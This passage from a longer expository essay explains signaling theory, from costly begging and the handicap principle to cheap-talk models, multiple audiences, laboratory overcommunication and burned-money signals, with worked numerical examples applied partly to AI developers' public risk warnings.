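healthy chicks stay silent if *b* ≤ *c* + *kd*

The parent must also want to respond this way, which requires *ka* ≥ *d* ≥ *kb*.

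Suppose the relatedness of parent and offspring is *k* = 0.5. The parent gives up *d* = 0.2 by feeding a chick, and the chick gains *a* = 0.6 if it is needy or *b* = 0.3 if it is healthy. Feeding a needy chick is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the parent, which exceeds the 0.2 it gives up. Feeding a healthy one is worth only 0.15. The table adds a third kind of chick, which is almost full and would gain only 0.08.

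| Chick | Payoff if it begs and is fed | Payoff if it is silent and unfed | Cost of begging that keeps it honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needy | 1.4 − *c* | 0.9 | 0.5 or less |
| Healthy | 1.4 − *c* | 1.2 | 0.2 or more |
| Almost full | 1.4 − *c* | 1.42 | Any cost, including zero |

Begging must cost between 0.2 and 0.5 if chicks are either needy or healthy, but it can be free if they are either needy or almost full. An almost-full chick would gain 0.08 from the food but lose *kd* = 0.1 through the parent's loss, because they share genes, so it doesn't want to be fed. In general, *c* can be zero whenever *b* is at most *kd*, because the chick and the parent then agree about whether the chick should be fed. Begging must be costly when some chicks are healthy because a healthy chick gains 0.3, and a chick wants the food if it gains more than 0.1, while the parent wants to give it only if the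 chick gains more than 0.4.

Honest begging can leave both parent and chick worse off than no begging. If half of all chicks are needy and half are healthy, a parent that hears no begging does best to feed every chick. Each chick then gets a payoff of 1.4 and the parent gets 1.3. With honest begging at the minimum cost of 0.2, each chick gets 1.2 and the parent averages 1.275. Both types of worker can likewise lose from signaling in Spence's model. *Maynard Smith revisited* simulated this game with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Within a range of values, most pairs learned to pass on the resource without any signal.

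In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that, under very general conditions, honest signals in the Sir Philip Sidney game can be cost-free. They also found that everyone does better with these signals than with the costly ones that earlier authors had studied.

### Partly honest begging

Begging can still carry information when it costs something, but less than the 0.2 needed to keep healthy chicks silent. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger (2013) studied *hybrid equilibria*, in which some healthy chicks beg and the parent feeds only some of the chicks that beg.

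If the other numbers stay the same but only 20 chicks in every 100 are needy and begging costs 0.05, all 20 needy chicks beg, and so do half of the 80 healthy ones. One beggar in three is then needy, and the average beggar would gain 0.4 from the food. Half of that is 0.2, which equals what the parent gives up, so the parent is indifferent and can feed some beggars and not others. If it feeds a quarter of them, a healthy chick that begs loses 0.05 but has a one-in-four chance of a net gain of 0.2. That chance is also worth 0.05 on average, so healthy chicks are indifferent to begging, and neither side has a reason to change.

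This is partial separation, as in the used-car market where a third of lemon sellers offered warranties. The likelihood ratio is 2, since needy chicks beg twice as often as healthy ones. Lowering the cost of begging doesn't change this ratio. At a cost of 0.02, the same share of healthy chicks would beg, but the parent would feed only one beggar in ten. A low-cost signal can therefore stay informative while the receiver becomes less willing to act on it.

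*An Evolutionary Comparison* used computer simulations of cases where either partly honest signaling or the full handicap equilibrium could evolve, and partly honest signaling emerged far more often. This suggests that the outcome the handicap principle describes may not be the likely one, even where it is possible.

### The cost of cheating

So far, begging has had the same cost for every chick, but suppose the cost differs between needy and healthy chicks. Needy chicks beg as long as their own cost is at most 0.5, and healthy chicks stay silent as long as theirs is at least 0.2. The needy chicks' cost can therefore be zero. Begging would then be perfectly honest and no chick would bear a cost, because the healthy chicks, the only ones for whom begging is costly, stay silent. *One problem, too many solutions* (Számadó, Czégel and Zachar, 2019) makes the same point as a restriction on earlier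 theory. Influential models had predicted a unique cost of honest begging, proportional to the parent's loss, but this follows only if the cost doesn't depend on the chick's condition.

In the used-car market, too, warranties were reliable signals because of their cost to sellers of bad cars, not because of the 500 dollars that sellers of good cars paid.

Hurd (1995) made this argument for signals that come in a few distinct levels, and Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, extended it to signals of any size. In their simplest model, an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality and incurs no cost. Such an abrupt penalty is unrealistic, but they showed that smooth cost functions can keep signals honest at almost as low a cost. A male must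 lose at least as much as he gains by exaggerating slightly, which determines how steeply the cost rises around his true quality but not the total cost of his signal. If the cost stays close to zero until he nears his true quality and then climbs sharply, honest males incur almost no cost.

Grafen found large costs because the example fixed their form in advance, as survival raised to the power of the signal. Lachmann and colleagues call this a strong and arbitrary constraint. Penn and Számadó add that Grafen's equations determine only marginal costs, and that the positive total costs depend on a separate assumption that the worst signalers incur none. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023), Számadó, Zachar and colleagues presented a general method for finding every possible cost function. They found that the cost to honest signalers has no effect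 on whether honesty is stable. That cost can even be negative, meaning that the signal would benefit its sender even if no one responded.

Some critics now want to drop the language of costs. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that honesty depends on a *trade-off*, meaning that an animal can't have more of one thing without having less of another. A weak male who enlarges his ornament loses more in survival than he gains in matings, and explaining his behavior requires both the loss and the gain.

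Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, give a related account that does not rely on the idea of a test. In a made-up example, a male divides a budget between ornament and survival, and his fitness is the product of the two amounts. An even split maximizes his fitness, so a male with a budget of 10 does best by putting 5 into his ornament, and a male with a budget of 4 does best by putting in 2. Healthier males end up with larger ornaments because they have larger budgets. If the male with a budget of 4 put 3 into his ornament, his fitness would fall from 4 to 3.

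Defenders of the handicap principle reply that they meant most of this all along. Biernaskie and colleagues (2018) describe the principle as the idea that low-quality males would not ultimately benefit from faking an extravagant signal. In an earlier paper, Biernaskie and others wrote that costly signaling theory is fundamentally about the potential cost of faking, and that it covers honest signals that cost very little. Grafen also stated in his original paper that a signal could not work if it were equally costly to good and bad males. The defenders can also cite a concession by Lachmann and colleagues. When a signal's cost comes from the body's own limits, as with a peacock's train, the cost function probably cannot take the shape that makes honesty free, so honest animals will almost inevitably bear some cost.

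This reply defends Grafen's mechanism but not Zahavi's principle. If the cost of faking is what matters, a signal that costs honest signalers nothing can still be reliable, provided lying would be ruinous.

### Signals that cannot be faked and signals that rivals police

Some signals are impossible to fake, rather than just unprofitable to fake, because a physical constraint ties them to the quality they reveal. Biologists call such a signal an *index*. The usual examples are the calls of toads and stags, because their sound depends on the caller's size. An index can be honest without being costly. Grafen preferred not to call such displays signals, because the receiver observes the quality directly. He compared this to judging athletes' fitness, which is easier when they run a race than when they lounge in the dressing room.

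In practice, it is hard to tell whether an animal cannot fake a signal or would lose by faking it. Some researchers held that weak red deer stags are physically unable to roar as much as strong ones. Nur and Hasson (1984) answered that weak stags could roar more, but the harm to them would outweigh the benefit. Penn and Számadó suggest calling such traits "putative indices" until someone demonstrates that they cannot be faked.

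Other signals take so little effort to make that any animal could in principle produce them. A male house sparrow has a patch of black throat feathers, called a bib, which biologists long took to be a badge of fighting ability. A larger bib is easy to grow, but rivals can test a bird's strength by starting a fight, which could deter a weak sparrow from bluffing. The bluffer is the one punished, so honest birds lose little by signaling.

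Lachmann and colleagues use this contrast to predict where costly signals will appear. A peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality before she mates or punish him later, so the signal itself has to be costly. Sparrows can check one another's signals, so those signals need not be costly. Among people, costly signals should be most common when the encounter happens only once, when nobody can verify the claim, and when the gain from deception exceeds any likely punishment.

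Punishment has weaknesses of its own. It depends on how the receiver reads the signal, so if sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds will get into harmful fights too. Punishers may also care only about lies that harm them. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer who was promised 30 will be angry, but one who was told 10 probably won't be, although the statements are equally false.

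### Tests on animals

Measuring honest animals' signaling costs cannot settle the question, because the corrected theory allows those costs to be any size. Such measurements do count against Zahavi's claim that waste is essential. Bergstrom and Lachmann cite evidence that nestling birds use little energy when begging, and Penn and Számadó list studies of the peacock's train among those that failed to find the high costs the handicap principle predicts. A better test is to alter an animal's signal and see what happens to the animal.

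*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports such an experiment on a cooperative fish with a horizontal stripe on its face. The researchers darkened the stripe on some fish, lightened it on others and compared both with a control group. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as the controls, and those with lightened stripes 1.5 times as much. This supports the idea that other fish punish false signals. But the attacks on the paler fish don't fit the example of the car dealer, in which only exaggeration provokes anger. The fish seem to react to any mismatch between the signal and the animal.

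Paper wasps provide similar evidence. Females with more broken black facial patterns are better fighters, and rivals avoid them. Researchers can make a weak wasp bluff by altering its face, and according to *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, such studies suggest that punishment could keep the markings reliable. But the markings don't depend on fighting ability alone. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* compared six populations and found that the patterns differed greatly between them and also varied with temperature, body size and parasites.

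The textbook example, the sparrow's bib, has held up worst. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* pooled published and unpublished studies of whether males with larger bibs are more dominant. An earlier review had found a medium to large effect. The new average was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in the unpublished studies it was essentially zero. Effects in published studies had also shrunk over time. Punishment can't explain why the bib is an honest signal of dominance if bib size doesn't predict dominance.

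The doubt extends beyond sparrows. *Fifty Years Later, and We Still Don't Know About Badges of Status* (Sánchez‐Tójar and D'Amelio, 2026) reanalyzed 72 studies covering 54 species and found an average correlation of 0.19 between coloration and aggression, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation. The range in which the results of similar studies should fall ran from −0.67 to above 1, the highest value a correlation can take, so the average is a poor guide to any particular species. The reanalysis also corrected a coding mistake that had affected a quarter of the original results, and found problems in 8 of the 11 studies whose data it extracted again. Badges that take little to produce and are backed by punishment remain possible in theory, and the fish experiment suggests that some exist, but there is no good evidence yet that they are common.

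## Cheap talk: when costless messages are informative

Warranties, degrees and ornaments can be informative because lying with them is costly. Most of what people tell one another costs nothing to say, yet they still learn from it. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* when they also bind nobody and the listener can't check them. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that these messages still affect the speaker, because the listener acts on them. A speaker who shares the listener's aims, as in the bomb disposal squad, would lose by misleading the listener.

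### When the speaker has no reason to lie

Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together but are driving separately. Their town has three good restaurants and a worse one at the station. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at the station is worth 1, and eating alone is worth nothing or less. If Susan says she is going to the second restaurant, Roberto has no reason to doubt her. Her message is *self-signaling*, meaning she wants him to believe it if and only if it is true. It is also *self-committing*, because if she thinks he believes it, her best choice is to go there.

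A message can be self-committing without being self-signaling. Suppose two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. When Artemis says she will hunt stag, the message is self-committing because she will want to hunt stag if she expects Calliope to join her. But it isn't self-signaling, because even if she secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she would like Calliope to believe her so that she gets 8 instead of 7. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 87.5% sure that Artemis will, so a little doubt is enough to stop her. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a message is not credible. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would help the hunters a good deal.

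In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither self-signaling nor self-committing. Suppose two business partners each get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does, but if only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each wants the other to believe a promise to work hard, and neither has a reason to keep one. Axios described the AI labs' debate about slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, a lab's bare announcement that it will pause if its rivals do should persuade nobody. If each lab would prefer a joint pause to racing ahead alone, the labs are more like the hunters, and the announcement might persuade rivals. But they would still have to consider that a lab planning to carry on would say the same thing.

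When people talk about facts instead of plans, only self-signaling matters. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally wants the job that suits her ability, the employer will believe what she says about it. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns as little from her claim as from an applicant's word in Spence's model.

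Even when Sally has no reason to lie, there is an equilibrium in which the employer ignores her. If her words will be ignored, she might as well choose them at random, and the employer is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one. Similarly, if the public treated every corporate warning as noise, companies would have no reason to choose their warnings carefully, and the warnings would in fact be noise.

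Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd in Sally's case. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a statement, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The usual mathematical tools cannot capture this reasoning. The intuitive criterion, for example, asks who would gain from sending an unexpected signal. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of theory and experiments, explains that this criterion has no effect on cheap talk. Any equilibrium outcome can also arise from an equilibrium in which senders use every available message, so no message is unexpected.

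### Crawford and Sobel's model

Most speakers and listeners have interests that only partly agree. The standard model of this case comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), whose paper has the same title as the later survey. Suppose an adviser knows how severe a risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an official knows only that every level is equally likely. The official listens to the adviser and then chooses a level of precaution, *a*. If the true risk is *t*, the official wants *a* to equal *t*, while the adviser wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, the adviser's *bias*. Both of them know *b*, and each loses the square of the distance from what they want:

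official's loss = (*a* − *t*)²

adviser's loss = (*a* − *t* − *b*)²

The adviser cannot credibly report an exact number. If the official took reports at face value, the adviser would add *b* to the truth. If the official subtracted *b* to correct for this, the adviser would add 2*b*, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explain that talk can still be useful because a meaningful message need not be precise. If the official recognizes only "low", "medium" and "high", the adviser can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may lead to more precaution than even the adviser wants.

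Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser divides the scale into intervals and in effect reveals only which one contains the risk. Dean derives the intervals for a mirror-image version, in which the receiver has the bias, and the same steps work here.

Once the official knows which interval contains the risk, the best response is its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise the adviser would want to move the boundary. The adviser's ideal response there is the boundary plus *b*, so it must lie halfway between the two midpoints. The lower midpoint is half the lower interval's length below the boundary, and the upper midpoint is half the upper interval's length above it. So:

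½ × lower length + *b* = ½ × upper length − *b*

upper length = lower length + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths must add up to 1:

*NL* + 4*b* × (1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) = *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

*L* has to be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

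With a bias of 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The three intervals have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467. The official responds to the three messages with precautions of 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. At the upper boundary, the adviser would like a precaution of 0.517, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.733.

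The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several levels of bias. The last column compares the official's average loss with the loss from hearing nothing.

| Adviser's bias *b* | Number of intervals | Boundaries | Official's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 100% |

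Two intervals are possible only if 4*b* is less than 1, so the adviser conveys nothing once the bias *b* reaches 0.25. Even then, the adviser and the official agree on a lot, since both want more precaution against larger risks.

The adviser suffers from this too. The official's response is right on average, so the adviser's average loss is the official's loss plus *b*². With a bias of 0.05, the official loses about 0.016 and the adviser about 0.018. If the adviser could guarantee exact reports, the official would lose nothing and the adviser would lose only 0.0025.

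### Vague words and known exaggerators

A moderate bias makes the adviser vague but doesn't let the adviser fool the official. Suppose the adviser calls every risk above 0.467 "extreme". Most of these statements are exaggerations if taken literally, but the official knows how the adviser uses the word and responds with 0.733 instead of 1. The official loses detail because "extreme" covers more than half the scale.

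The adviser is also more precise about small risks than large ones. With a bias of 0.05, the lowest category covers 13% of the scale and the highest covers 53%. An AI developer known to gain from sounding alarmed could therefore be more precise about low levels of danger than high ones. For a developer that gains from sounding calm, the pattern reverses, and its warnings about serious danger can be more precise than its reassurances. This is probably the model's most useful lesson for AI warnings, but it only helps an audience that knows whether the developer gains from sounding alarmed or calm.

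Some listeners take exaggerations literally. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) describes an equilibrium, for a scale with no upper limit, in which the adviser overstates the risk by the adviser's bias, *b*, divided by the chance that the listener is naive. If *b* is 0.05 and the chance is one in four, the adviser adds 0.2. A sophisticated listener subtracts 0.2 and learns the truth, while a naive one overreacts by 0.2. The adviser doesn't exaggerate further because a naive listener is already doing more than the adviser wants.

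On a scale with a maximum, sophisticated listeners can learn the exact risk only when it is lower, because the adviser runs out of stronger things to say. Teaching naive listeners about bias can then perversely shrink the range of risks that sophisticated listeners can learn exactly, because the adviser has less to lose by exaggerating when fewer listeners are naive.

Crawford and Sobel's model also has less informative equilibria. With a bias of 0.05, the adviser could use two categories divided at 0.4, or just one, which is babbling. Crawford and Sobel favored the equilibrium with the most categories because both parties would choose it before the adviser learned the risk. Farrell proposed a different test that rejects an equilibrium if some senders could gain by making a new and believable statement. But Blume, Lai and Lim report that whenever informative talk is possible in this model,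 Farrell's test rejects every equilibrium. A later rule by Chen, Kartik and Sobel rejects any equilibrium in which the sender with the lowest possible risk would rather reveal it. Under general conditions, this rule selects the most informative equilibrium.

### Regulators, investors and customers

A public warning usually has more than one audience. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a sender who knows which of two situations is true and talks to two receivers. In each situation, the sender gains or loses by having a receiver believe the truth rather than the opposite. The sender can be honest with one receiver in private only if the truth brings no loss in either situation. In public, only the sum of the gains and losses from both receivers matters.

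Suppose a developer knows whether its new model is dangerous or safe. As before, investors who want powerful models reward the developer for sounding alarmed, while regulators and customers reward it for sounding calm. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Audience | Developer's gain from the truth if the model is dangerous | Developer's gain from the truth if the model is safe | Can the developer be believed? |
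|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators alone | −3 | 3 | No |
| Investors alone | 4 | −2 | No |
| Regulators and investors | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Customers alone | −2 | 2 | No |
| All three | −1 | 3 | No |

If the developer spoke to each audience privately, it would always tell regulators that the model is safe and investors that it is dangerous, so neither audience would learn anything. When both hear the same statement, the developer does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. Their own example is a firm that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

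Once customers are also listening, the developer loses by admitting that the model is dangerous, so nobody can believe its public statement that the model is safe. Farrell and Gibbons call it *subversion* when a sender could be honest with one receiver in private but not with another listening. Negotiations between heads of state can fail this way if every statement is public.

Two audiences can also discipline a speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model, as in an extension by Goltsman and Pavlov. Suppose a developer wants investors to respond as if the danger were 0.35 higher than it is, and regulators as if it were 0.25 lower. Either bias alone would make talk useless. If the developer cares equally about both audiences, its bias in a public statement is the average of the two, 0.05, which is small enough for the statement to convey three categories of danger.

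A developer that can speak credibly may still prefer to stay silent. Suppose that, if it says nothing, regulators leave it alone and investors keep paying for a powerful model. Silence then gives the developer a payoff of 4 if the model is dangerous and 3 if it is safe, while telling regulators and investors the truth gives it 1 in either case. Farrell and Gibbons give a similar example of a boss who won't tell two candidates which of them will get a promotion, because both will stay as long as neither knows.

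Their results depend on having only two situations. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three situations, a sender can sometimes inform the receivers in private even though no public statement would be credible. Experiments give some support to the broader idea. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that senders conveyed more when full honesty was an equilibrium than when babbling was the only one, and that adding a second audience changed what they communicated.

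### More speakers and repeated talk

Listeners can sometimes learn more from two biased experts than from one. In work that Blume, Lai and Lim review, Krishna and Morgan showed that two experts may both reveal the exact truth if their biases aren't too large, because the listener can respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts the experts. Battaglini showed that when the experts' biases are opposed and there is only one question, this truth-telling depends on the listener holding implausible beliefs about disagreements that never happen in equilibrium.

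Learning from biased experts is easier when there are several questions. Suppose an official needs to know how much a new model would help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. One company wants the official to overreact to the cyber risk but has no bias about biology, and a second company is biased about biology but not about cyber. The official can then ask each company about the subject on which it is unbiased. Battaglini proved a more general version, in which the listener asks each expert a combination of questions on which their interests match.

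This requires the listener to know the biases. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran an experiment in which two senders with private biases sent messages to a receiver at the same time. The senders consistently exaggerated, increasingly so as the experiment went on, and communication broke down.

An unreliable channel can make messages more informative. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes an example by Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon gets lost half the time. One type of sender wants the receiver to identify it, while another would rather imitate the first than be exposed. If pigeons always arrived, silence would expose the second type, so it would send a pigeon too. When pigeons often get lost, silence could come from either type, so the second type can stay silent without being exposed. The receiver can then infer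 that any pigeon that arrives came from the first type.

Repeated talk gives speakers a reputation to protect. If a lie raises the speaker's payoff by 1 today but lowers it by 0.2 on each later occasion because listeners no longer trust the speaker, more than five later occasions are enough to deter the lie. In a model where some senders always tell the truth, Olszewski (2004) showed that a sender who cares enough about seeming honest will reveal everything. But reputation gives little protection when one lie is worth more than all later trust. Sobel (1985) modeled an adviser who may be an enemy. An enemy builds trust by giving accurate advice, then exploits that trust when the stakes are high enough. Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser less candid. In Morris's (2001) model, an unbiased adviser may avoid saying something true because a biased adviser would say it too.

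### Overcommunication in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested a version of Crawford and Sobel's model, mostly with undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer picked a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded it by a fixed amount, the bias. Nobody played with the same partner twice, so reputation played no part.

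The table gives correlations from the main sessions and from the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means the two numbers move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Sender's bias | Secret number and message, predicted | Secret number and message, actual | Message and choice, predicted | Message and choice, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
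| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew, and receivers relied on them less. But at every bias except the smallest, senders revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than the theory allows. Cai and Wang call this *overcommunication*. It remained when they changed the payoffs or gave senders less reliable information, and 31 rounds of practice at the largest bias did not reduce it.

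At that bias, in 332 of 580 plays, senders claimed that the number was 9. The true average in those cases was about 6.0, and receivers chose 6.6 on average. The messages were informative, but receivers didn't discount them enough. They earned an average of 65.8 points, when they would have earned 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

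Buyers made a similar mistake in an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, which Blume, Lai and Lim describe. Sellers knew the quality of an asset and could make any claim about it. In theory, no trade should have taken place, because the conflict of interest was too great for the claims to mean anything. But buyers often believed exaggerated claims and overpaid, which was the main reason more trades took place than when sellers could not talk.

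Cai and Wang explain overcommunication by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe what they are told. Other senders exaggerate because they assume receivers will believe them, and other receivers correct for that exaggeration. About three quarters of the participants fitted one of these patterns or a more sophisticated one. In *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) name preferences, such as a preference for telling the truth, as the other main explanation in the literature.

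The finding has held up well. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar overcommunication among participants in Taiwan. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reviews 25 years of experiments and concludes that people convey less as their interests diverge, as the model predicts, but that the model's main prediction about their messages and actions has little or no support. It is unclear how far the extra honesty of students playing for small sums extends to companies, which can have professionals choose their words.

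There is also evidence of informative cheap talk in real markets. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) studies millions of online bargaining interactions and argues that some sellers choose round asking prices to show that they would accept less to sell quickly. Items listed at multiples of 100 dollars received offers 8 to 12% lower but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. Typing a round number costs nothing, but a patient seller has little reason to do it because it attracts lower offers.

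## Equal sacrifices and binding promises as signals

When the sender's and receiver's interests differ too much for words to be informative, the sender can back the words with a sacrifice. Burning money costs every type of sender the same, but it can still be informative, as advertising can, because some senders gain more than others from being believed.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser knows the true risk, *t*, and wants more precaution than the official does, by a bias, *b*. Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the official raises the level of precaution from 0.5 to 0.6. An adviser who knows that the risk is 0.8 gains 0.06 from this, while one who knows that it is 0.6 gains only 0.02. If the adviser had to sacrifice 0.04 to get the increase, only an adviser who knew that the risk was 0.8 would do it.

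### Revealing an exact risk

Suppose the adviser can publicly burn any amount, *m*, before the official acts. The adviser's loss is then:

adviser's loss = (*a* − *t* − *b*)² + *m*

Here *a* is the official's level of precaution. If each risk has its own amount, *m*(*t*), an official who sees *m*(*s*) concludes that the risk is *s* and sets *a* equal to *s*. An adviser who knows that the risk is *t* but burns the amount for *s* therefore loses:

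(*s* − *t* − *b*)² + *m*(*s*)

Honesty is the adviser's best choice only if a slight exaggeration brings no gain. The derivative of this loss with respect to *s* is 2(*s* − *t* − *b*) + *m*′(*s*), which must be zero when *s* equals *t*. That gives *m*′(*t*) = 2*b*. An adviser with no risk to report has no reason to burn anything, so *m*(0) is zero and:

*m*(*t*) = 2*bt*

With this schedule, the adviser's loss is *b*² + 2*bt* + (*s* − *t*)². Any misreport, up or down, adds the square of its size to the loss, so the adviser does best to burn the amount set for the true risk, and the official learns the exact risk.

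This precision leaves the adviser much worse off. With a bias of 0.05, the average loss is 0.0525, compared with about 0.018 under cheap talk with three categories. The adviser prefers full revelation to babbling, where the official ignores the advice, only if (*t* − ½)² is greater than *b*, which means only for very small and very large risks. Once the bias reaches 0.25, where cheap talk stops working, no adviser prefers full revelation. It can still persist, because an official who expects it would take an adviser who burned nothing to be reporting no risk.

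In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) let the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model burn money and found a very wide range of equilibria. Every cheap-talk equilibrium survives, because an adviser has no reason to burn money if the official will ignore it. Full revelation is also possible, as are equilibria in which the adviser uses words for smaller risks and burns money for larger ones.

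Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in their main theorem but confirmed that full revelation is an equilibrium. Kartik also showed that, outside rare borderline cases, burning money cannot make words informative if they would be uninformative without it. The amount burned may still tell the official something, but two different messages sent with the same sacrifice will get the same response.

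### When the sender can burn only a little

A sender's budget limits how much they can reveal by burning money. Kartik proved that as the maximum amount a sender can burn approaches zero, every equilibrium comes close to a cheap-talk equilibrium.

To see why, suppose the bias is 0.05 and one adviser reveals a risk of exactly 0.6. A second adviser, who knows of a risk of 0.55, would like a response of 0.6 and so is tempted to copy the first one's signal. Signaling honestly would get the second adviser a response of at most 0.575, so copying gains at least 0.025², or 0.000625. If nobody can sacrifice that much, nothing prevents the copying. The same argument rules out exact revelation of any risk above 0.05. Revealing the highest risk under the full schedule takes a sacrifice of 0.1, which is 160 times 0.000625. A token sacrifice therefore lets advisers convey almost nothing beyond what they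 could with words alone.

It could still help show which cheap-talk equilibrium people will end up in. In a longer version of the paper, *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005), Kartik found that under a strict rule about how officials read unexpected signals, the equilibria approach the most informative cheap talk as the budget shrinks. Kartik advises caution about this result because the rule is so strict.

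In *Money talks?* (2011, final version 2015), De Haan, Offerman and Sloof let people communicate with both words and money. The experiment had 220 participants at the University of Amsterdam and ran over 45 rounds. Each sender saw a number between 0 and 10, could send a free message about it, and could also burn points. The bias was 1, 2 or 4. To reveal the number 8 by burning points, a sender would have had to burn 16 at the smallest bias and 64 at the largest, which exceeded the basic payment of 60 points a round.

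Senders mostly relied on words. In the last 20 rounds, the correlation between their messages and the receivers' choices was 0.94 at a bias of 1, 0.82 at a bias of 2 and 0.45 at a bias of 4, where in theory words alone should convey nothing. Few senders burned points when the bias was small. As it grew, those who had seen high numbers burned points more often, and only they earned more by doing so.

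These senders had no stronger message to send, because others were already exaggerating and a claim of 10 no longer distinguished a true 10 from a 7. Senders who burned points exaggerated less, and receivers discounted their messages less. But they burned far fewer points than the theory predicts, and Kartik's model of lying costs, which leaves out burning, fitted the data best. People seem to turn to sacrifice mainly when exaggeration has made their words less informative. AI developers who have already warned of human extinction may be in this position, because they have no stronger warning to give.

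### Sunk costs and tied hands

Governments face a similar problem when they threaten war, since even a state that would give in has reason to say it will fight. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make such threats credible. A leader can *sink costs* by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or *tie hands* by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Political scientists call this punishment an *audience cost*.

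Suppose a resolved state values a territory at 40 and an unresolved state values it at 10. Fighting gives either state an even chance of keeping the territory but lowers its payoff by 18, so a fight is worth 2 to the resolved state and −13 to the unresolved one. Giving in is worth 0 to both. Rivals always challenge a state they expect to give in, but half would stay away if they were sure it would fight. The table shows each state's average payoff from three choices, assuming rivals take either signal as proof of resolve.

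| State | No signal | Sunk cost of 6 | Promise with a penalty of 12 for backing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 2 | 15 | 21 |
| Unresolved | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both signals distinguish the resolved state from the unresolved one. The sunk cost lowers either state's payoff by 6 regardless of what happens next, and it works because deterring rivals is worth more to the resolved state. The promise doesn't lower the resolved state's payoff, because that state never backs down. An unresolved state that made the promise would face an even chance of a challenge, and if challenged it would back down and incur the penalty.

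For the general conditions, write *F* for the share of rivals who would stay away if they were sure of a fight. Let *V* and *v* be the values of the territory to the resolved and unresolved states, and *W* the resolved state's payoff from war. Then:

a sunk cost *s* separates the states if *Fv* ≤ *s* ≤ *F*(*V* − *W*)

a promise with penalty *s* separates them if *s* ≥ *Fv* / (1 − *F*)

In the example, the sunk cost must be between 5 and 19, and the penalty must be at least 10. The minimum penalty is higher than the minimum sunk cost because a bluffer incurs the penalty only when a rival calls the bluff. The condition for promises assumes that an unresolved state would rather give in at once than make the promise and then have to fight.

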